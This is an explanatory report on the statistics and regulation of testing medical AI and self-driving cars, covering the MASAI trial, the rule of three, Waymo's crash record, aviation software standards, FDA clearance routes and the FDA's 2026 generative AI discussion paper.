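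The MASAI team's solution is to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to each woman. This is quick, and it would reveal whether a new version gives low scores to known cancers. But it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. It would also slightly underrate a better system, because a cancer that only the new version detects, and that nobody has diagnosed since, would count as a false alarm.

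If an update leaves everyone's job the same, testing it on stored images and then running it silently seems a reasonable substitute for a new trial. Those checks seem insufficient if the update changes who reads the images. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found only six cancers in the 30,464 mammograms that scored 1 to 7. A screening programme short of radiologists might be tempted to let the software clear such mammograms alone, which MASAI did not test. Jessie Gommers says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one of them still has to read every mammogram.

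## How much testing shows that a serious failure is rare

A randomised trial compares averages, so it can miss serious failures that are too rare to change them. If the AI system in MASAI had a one-in-50,000 chance of seriously harming each woman, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that it seriously harmed none of the 53,043 women in its group. Showing that a failure is this rare takes a large number of cases, which can be calculated.

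### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

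p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system is tested on n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 cases without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1% at that confidence level, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero.

Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards n. If a test measures how often a model misses pneumonia, n is the number of tested patients who have pneumonia.

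The 95% confidence level is a convention. At 99% confidence the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.6/n, and at 50% it is 0.7/n, so a developer who accepts 50% confidence could claim a failure rate below 1% after only 70 cases without a failure.

### When failures occur, cluster or follow an update

Each failure during a test raises the bound.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 |
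|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. A team that extends its test after each failure until the bound looks acceptable gives itself several chances to pass, so its real confidence is below 95%.

The shortest test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in 20,000 cases has half the failure rate the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. It has a 76% chance of passing the longer test that allows ten failures.

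Clustered test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose a hospital group tests a model on 30,000 scans, 100 from each of 300 scanners, and a fault depends entirely on the scanner. If the test finds no failures, it provides only as much evidence about that fault as 300 independent cases would. This rules out a fault that affects more than about 1% of scanners, but the model could still fail for every patient scanned on an affected scanner.

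Software failures tend to cluster because every copy has the same defects. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three driverless Waymo taxis drove into a construction zone in one incident on 5 November 2026. Three human drivers would have been less likely to make the same mistake together.

If a developer updates the software after 20,000 of 30,000 clean cases, the new version has a record of only 10,000, so its bound is 3 in 10,000. Counting the earlier cases as well assumes that the update made nothing worse. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, who thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Applied strictly, this would leave a frequently updated system with almost no record.

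Even an update meant to fix a fault needs fresh evidence. Waymo said that by November 2025 it had corrected software that sometimes let its cars pass stopped school buses. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that most of the violations happened after that date. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March 2026. To estimate a failure rate from that, we would need to know how many school buses its cars have met since then.

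### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The number of miles without a death needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless fleet does no worse is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock then asked two harder questions and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes.

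| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

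Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, since (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. For the last row, let H be the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate:

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 gives 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference between the rates is squared, so demonstrating a small improvement takes an enormous number of miles. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion.

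Showing a large improvement takes much less driving. A fleet that cut deaths by 80% would have about an 87% chance of passing a test of 580 million miles that allowed two deaths. The required distance also depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles in the US since 2014. At 1.4, the distance a fleet must drive without a death falls to 214 million miles.

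Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. This reduces the required test distance to about a million miles, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. Using interval cancers to stand in for deaths from breast cancer relies on the same kind of assumption.

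Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive self-driving cars far enough to prove them safe before release. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had covered 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but it drove most of them while carrying the public. The early passengers and everyone who shared the road with them therefore faced any risk from the cars before this evidence existed.

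### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
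| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The first two rows have plenty of events. If the benchmark is right, the reduction in injury crashes is between about 79% and 85%, allowing only for chance. The range for serious crashes is wider, from about 85% to 99%, because there were only three, but it is still far from zero.

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its page gives the reduction in each city as 100%. These single-city figures need more care, and the rule of three shows how much they differ.

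| City | Miles (millions) | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the bound is well below the human rate, but in Austin it is only just below it. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious-injury crash, so the 100% figure there is weak evidence.

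Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. They also raised the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

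The company's researchers have published peer-reviewed papers using these methods. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and that a 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million. The reduction has stayed at about 80% while the distance has grown nearly fortyfold, which is some evidence that the early result was not luck. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the later paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

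Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion with different methods. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how they removed duplicates from federal crash reports and judged which of the remaining crashes a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Even if the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still have been 37% below that of human drivers.

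Both benchmarks include drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, also compared Waymo with drivers of only the newest cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than human drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

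### What critics dispute

The critics' case is strongest on deaths. Zipper reports that Waymo cars were involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, divides the miles by the deaths and gets a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles.

Two events are too few to support that comparison. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from 85% below the American average to more than four times that average. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. When several cars collide and someone dies, the national rate spreads that death over the miles of all the cars, whereas Raifman's method counts it in full against one fleet. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough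 to judge its death rate. Koopman estimates that about 2 billion miles would be enough, which Waymo would reach around 2035 at its early 2026 pace.

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and lacked the raw data. Waymo points to the crash and location data it publishes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* concedes that outside analysis would be more credible, but notes that the data were available to anyone who wanted to try. The IIHS study, which appeared six months after Zipper's article, partly addresses Liu's complaint, although it relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

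Liu also suggested that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier because passengers often don't wear seat belts. But so far, only about 2% of Waymo's injury crashes have been serious, compared with nearly 6% in the human benchmark. Koopman notes that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger, which leaves fewer people in the car to hurt. That can't explain most of the reduction, because the count includes people outside the car, and Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

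Missy Cummings of George Mason University points out that remote staff help the cars in difficult situations. The crash rate therefore reflects the software and the staff together. It is a fair measure of the taxi service, but it may not predict the crash rate with fewer staff per car.

The most serious limitation may be where Waymo has driven. Its comparison covers only surface streets, and Liu says most of its driving has been on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". The state said the cars kept entering active construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had already paused freeway driving in May because of construction zones (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV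 bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). It then filed a recall for the fault but had no remedy yet (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

The failures in construction zones caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in any crash rate. They are compatible with the good record on city streets, because a fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still handle one uncommon situation badly. The average will not show this until that situation becomes common or someone dies. Koopman expects the public to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident, regardless of the overall statistics.

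### Why aviation doesn't rely on testing alone

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before self-driving cars. Aviation regulators expect any failure that would probably cause a crash to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies of the software running day and night.

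*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that redundancy doesn't avoid the long testing needed to show that failure is rare. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same task, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Knight and Leveson found in a 1986 experiment that different programmers tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs. Proving that the two programs are independent enough would take about as much testing as proving directly that they rarely fail together.

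Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), considered what a clean record says about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the chance of running for another s hours without failure, after t clean hours, is:

t ÷ (t + s)

If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and about one chance in a million of running another billion. Anyone who claims a failure rate of one per billion hours after an ordinary test must therefore have had other strong reasons to believe it.

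In aviation, those other reasons come mainly from how engineers build the software. They write down what it must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and have other people review the work. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in every decision can affect that decision's result. Aircraft also carry backup systems, and investigators study incidents as well as crashes. The main software standard, DO-178C, requires more software checks when a failure would be more serious. It doesn't assign the software a failure probability, and a good process can't prove a rate of one in a billion either.

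This approach is difficult to apply to neural networks. A reviewer can find the line of code that limits an aircraft's angle of climb, but can't find a line that defines what pneumonia looks like to a network. Self-driving companies partly make up for this with simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The company ran this test itself, and a simulation can only cover situations that someone thought to include.

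### What medicine can borrow from driving

Many failures in medicine are common enough that researchers can measure them without hundreds of millions of cases. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI missed about a fifth of the cancers, and a few hundred cancers are enough to estimate a rate that high reasonably well.

Failures in medicine can be hard to recognise. A car crash leaves damage, witnesses and sensor records, but a missed cancer can stay hidden for years. By then the developer may have updated the software several times, so the results may describe a version no longer in use. The reference diagnosis can also be wrong. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, even a perfect model will appear to fail about 6 times in 300, so a test of that size will almost never show zero failures.

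Suppose a hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that a chatbot gives fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000. Clinicians would have to check about 30,000 answers and find nothing dangerous, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each, and they might miss some errors. Asking the same 300 questions a hundred times each would give much weaker evidence than asking 30,000 different questions, because repeated answers to one question are not independent.

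Three practices from driving would still be useful in medicine: counting exposure, stating the human benchmark in advance, and measuring that benchmark locally. A hospital's software can record how many patients a model has scored, a number that injury reports lack. Local measurement matters because doctors' error rates probably vary between hospitals, much as crash rates vary between cities. Few hospitals know how often their own doctors miss a given disease, so they would have to measure this first, for example by having a second doctor read a random sample of scans.

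The third is mandatory reporting. American companies must report crashes of their self-driving cars to the federal regulator, but not the miles the cars drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage, and it couldn't calculate one for Waymo's competitors. A medical system that copied these rules would also need to require reporting of the number of patients.

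A pooled safety record like Waymo's is harder to build in medicine. Waymo runs its own cars, knows which software each one has and keeps sensor data from every crash. A medical developer sells to hospitals that choose their own thresholds, use different scanners and respond to alerts in different ways. A million cases without a serious failure at ten hospitals may therefore be little evidence that a model will be safe at an eleventh, just as Waymo's record on city streets was little evidence of how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes.

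## What regulators and reporting standards ask for, and the dispute over how much is enough

In the United States, a model can often be sold to hospitals after testing on a few hundred stored scans, partly because the FDA mostly compares new products with ones already on sale.

### Three routes to the American market

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes, from Class I for low risk to Class III for high risk. Companies that need its permission to sell a device use one of three main routes.

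| Route | Devices | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those that resemble a device already sold, known as the predicate | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness |

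*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k) clearance, 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval. The FDA's public summaries described a study for only 368 of them, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Where a summary gave the sample size, the median was 300.

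Whether 300 patients are enough depends on who is in the sample. If 150 of them are ill and a model detects 135, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 84% to 94%. If only 30 are ill and it detects 27, its sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval widens to about 74% to 97%. Neither sample would show much about a subgroup. The summaries reported patients' demographic characteristics for only 31 of the 691 devices.

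FDA reviewers see more than the public summaries, so some companies may have done studies that outsiders can't read. But clearance doesn't always require a clinical study. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, companies reported a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of the devices in that field and a retrospective analysis for 68.6%. For the other 22.8%, they reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to an earlier one, called a predicate.

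Comparison with a predicate also allows small losses to add up. Suppose a new device counts as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than 3 percentage points below its predicate's. After five such devices, each compared with the one before, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 75% without any device failing its comparison.

### Approving changes in advance

A company that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally has to apply again. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* looked at 69 AI devices for detection, diagnosis and triage and found eight products that companies had improved and resubmitted.

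A predetermined change control plan lets a company update its device without applying to the FDA again. The company states in its original application what it intends to change, how it will test each new version and what result a version must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release any version that meets it. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

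A good plan would limit the number of test attempts as well as set the pass mark. Suppose a plan requires a measured sensitivity of at least 90% in 150 ill patients, and a retrained model has a true sensitivity of 88%. The model has about a 27% chance of passing by luck. If the company trains five such models and tests each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 80%.

### Software that the FDA doesn't review

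Some medical software needs no FDA permission at all. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as the patient's records and clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and not to a patient.
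4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA issued new guidance on this law in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the guidance keeps the distinction between exempt software and devices. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) notes that under the guidance the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules in some cases, such as when software gives a single recommendation because only one option makes clinical sense. The 2022 version treated a single recommendation as a reason for review.

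The exemption assumes that professionals who can check a recommendation will do so, but the experiments with wrong suggestions give reason to doubt that. Exempt or unreviewed software can also spread widely, as Epic's sepsis model did when it reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

A product's regulatory status depends on what its maker says it is for, so two equally risky products can face different rules. Legal 500 warns investors that one marketing claim can change that status without any change to the technology. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives personalised wellness advice, and told MedTech Dive that it didn't need to apply to the FDA. The FDA doesn't regulate general chatbots either, although people ask them medical questions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, said many companies are sticking to unregulated uses until the FDA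 explains what it wants.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class, in Class IIa or higher. Its maker then needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to inspect devices. The maker must evaluate the clinical evidence and continue to collect data after sale, but the regulation does not generally require a randomised trial.

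The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI devices that need a notified body's approval. Developers must use suitable training data, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it and are aware of automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI. The regulated products had been due to comply in August 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of these duties.

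Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies device rules from 2002. These put much medical software in the lowest class, where companies certify their own products. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

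Britain decides separately whether a product can be sold and whether the health service should use it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the service on what to adopt, and can recommend a product for a limited period while hospitals collect more evidence. In 2025 it did so for four AI tools for detecting broken bones on X-rays. In 2023 it had asked for more research before hospitals used AI to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. This lets a country ask for modest evidence before sale and stronger evidence before routine use.

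### A survey of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
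| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcomes, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Even the 34 trials provide limited evidence. Companies sponsored 32 of them, 25 had 500 or fewer participants, and 28 used accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health as their main outcome. The survey describes all 34 as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

Abulibdeh and colleagues almost certainly missed some trials, because they looked for them by extracting registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries. A summary dates from clearance, so it can't mention a trial that began later, and it may omit one listed only on another country's registry. The researchers also searched PubMed for outcome studies, but only automatically, and they acknowledge that they could not read every summary.

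The survey's table lists no trials run solely in one country outside the United States, which can't be right. MASAI took place only in Sweden, is on the American registry, and tested a product that the FDA has cleared. The survey cites an early MASAI paper as background. The table lists only three trials for 1,059 radiology devices, so adding MASAI would raise the number of trials by a third.

Better searching would raise the figure of 34, but probably not enough to change the main finding. Han and colleagues found only 86 randomised trials of medical AI worldwide up to November 2023. Even if each had tested a different FDA-authorised device, they would have covered only about 6% of the 1,357 devices. The figure of three may also be too low, but Ong and colleagues' review also found few trials whose main outcome was death or disease.

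The number of devices is uncertain too. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company's press release about a peer-reviewed study, gives 1,430 authorisation records up to the end of 2025. Some products appear several times because the FDA cleared more than one version. A trial of one version can provide evidence about the others, so counting each version separately makes the lack of trials look somewhat worse than it is.

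Abulibdeh and colleagues use Epic's sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, to show what can go wrong when there is too little evidence. The FDA doesn't appear to have cleared either one, so they are better examples of the harm that unreviewed software can do than of weak standards for clearance.

### Which devices need an outcome trial

Many of the 1,357 devices could work well without a trial of patient outcomes. Some sharpen a scan, and others outline an organ so that a doctor doesn't have to draw it by hand. If the result is as good as before and the patient gets the same treatment, a trial that counted deaths would be expensive and would almost certainly show no difference.

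Lord, Irwig and Simes made a similar argument about medical tests in 2006. If a new test finds the same cases as an old one, and trials have shown that treating those cases helps, then evidence of accuracy is enough. If the new test finds additional cases, such as very small cancers, the trials may not apply to those patients, who may benefit less from treatment. By this reasoning, an AI tool that replaces a measurement may need only an accuracy study, but one that changes who gets treated needs a trial.

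Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of testing. Before clearance, companies would test devices on varied stored data and report demographics. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in ordinary care. After clearance, they would run a trial of at least 2,000 people across several centres, measuring patient outcomes.

These numbers are too small for many purposes. Suppose 4% of patients normally die within 90 days. A trial of 2,000 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the device cut deaths by more than half, to about 1.9%. Detecting a 17% reduction, like the one in the Taiwanese ECG trial, would take about 24,000 patients. If 2% of people have a disease, a study of 500 people would include only about ten who have it.

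The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, by GigHz's count. If the plan applied to all of them, with 2,000 people in each trial, it would also need more than 660,000 volunteers. Health services would do better to run fewer, larger trials, starting with the products most likely to change treatment.

### Reporting guidelines

Researchers have written checklists of what a paper should tell its readers, with a different one for each kind of study.

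| Guideline | Kind of study | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or validating a prediction model | Missing data, calibration, performance in subgroups |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Source of the test data, reference standard |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small live studies | How clinicians used the system, errors, safety problems |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Software version, handling of poor inputs, how staff acted on the output |

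PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether a study of a prediction model is likely to be biased and whether it applies to their own patients. It has 16 questions about how a model was built and 18 about how it was tested, covering the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis.

Authors often leave out many of the items on the checklists. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (2022), Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues checked 152 studies against the original TRIPOD list and found that the median study reported 39% of the items. Reports of trials are more complete. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (2024), Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues found that the median trial among 65 reported 90% of the CONSORT-AI items,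 although only ten mentioned using the guideline. Many of the 65 did not state the version of the algorithm, an omission Ong and colleagues also found.

Complete reporting doesn't make a model reliable. Lee and colleagues reported enough about their kidney models to show that one flagged nearly every patient in Boston, so readers can avoid it. Similarly, a study with a low risk of bias by PROBAST+AI can reliably show that a model performs poorly. The checklists also can't reveal unpublished studies.

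### The FDA's paper on generative AI

These routes and checklists suit a model with a fixed task, such as detecting a broken bone. Generative AI, which produces text or images, can receive almost any question and answer it in many ways. In September or later, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a possible exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol for medical decisions.

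On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to anything.

The paper proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, through telling someone what to do, to acting under supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives these examples from the paper:

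| Activity | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | Hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acting alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

For the FDA, adding "talk to your doctor" to a chatbot's instruction would not lower the instruction's risk. This seems right, since a patient told not to worry about chest pain may never call a doctor. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, because a chatbot can start with general facts and end by telling a patient to change a dose. It would count sending everyone to hospital as an error too.

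### Testing software like a doctor

Nobody can test a model on every question a patient might ask, so the FDA suggests a competency assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. Medical schools test a sample of what students know and then supervise their practice.

The assessment would begin with benchmarks for the whole product, not just its language model. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, refusing tasks outside the product's purpose, calculating doses, admitting uncertainty and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. The product's developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from tests on old patient records, through silent running and conversations with actors, to a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence.

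The comparison with doctors is imperfect because software that answers examination questions well may lack related skills that the examination doesn't test. People who answer well usually have those skills, which is why an examination can test only a sample of what a student knows. In the Oxford study, chatbots that did well at naming conditions on their own gave the public little help. Doctors also spend years working with patients under supervision before they get a medical licence.

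Realistic testing is therefore more informative than the benchmarks, though actors may describe their symptoms more clearly than frightened patients do. The paper also suggests comparing a product with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. DHInsights points out that it is unclear how the average-clinician standard would fit with legal liability when a patient is harmed.

### Less certainty before sale, more checking after

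The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product if the company monitors it more closely after sale. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The change would also let small companies earn money before paying for most of their evidence. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument about unexpected failures is sound.

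How well the trade protects patients depends on how quickly monitoring finds a problem. Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000, or about 50 a month. If clinicians review 500 random conversations a month and recognize every dangerous answer they read, they have a 39% chance of finding at least one in the first month. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 reviews, or six months, and by then the chatbot will have given about 300 dangerous answers.

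The same 3,000 reviews would be needed before sale, so monitoring doesn't reduce the work of finding a rare failure. It makes the test conversations more realistic but exposes patients to the failure during the test. That may be acceptable for advice about a rash but is hard to justify for stroke treatment.

The FDA has suggested such a trade before for other devices, but Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the agency has been reluctant, in her experience, to make it. Lawyers and regulatory specialists disagree about whether the FDA could adopt these ideas under existing law. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, but that monitoring may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the whole approach would almost certainly require new legislation.

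Senator Bill Cassidy has published a draft bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis and create a way to pay for AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Comments on the draft are due by 1 December.

### What people told the FDA

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, and that their advice differed widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a product needs. It objects to using them to decide which route a product must take, because a small change in a product's description could then greatly change its obligations, and companies would design products to fall just inside the easier category.

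The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" and would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This objection is useful because a general score can lead buyers to assume that a product can do things nobody has tested. But patients can easily ask a chatbot for help outside its listed tasks, so task-specific tests would need to include such requests.

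When the FDA earlier asked how to monitor AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements for everyone, MedTech Dive reports. The American Hospital Association called for risk-based monitoring, according to 24x7. On generative AI, AdvaMed, which represents device companies, considers the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants updated regulatory pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

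Some people think the FDA is looking at the wrong products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illness, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, including those not marketed for health. The two-axis scheme would help with these chatbots only if the FDA first decided they were devices.

### Three positions on sufficient evidence

Abulibdeh and colleagues want outcome trials before a product is widely used. Their best argument is that accuracy often doesn't lead to better health, and that companies have little reason to find out whether a product works once it is in general use. Their proposal is less strict than their title suggests, because it would allow sale before the outcome trial.

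Others would accept **accuracy evidence plus monitoring**. Innolitics argues for this from the companies' side, and Youssef and colleagues' case for recurring local validation gives it a stronger scientific basis. But monitoring accuracy doesn't show whether patients are better off.

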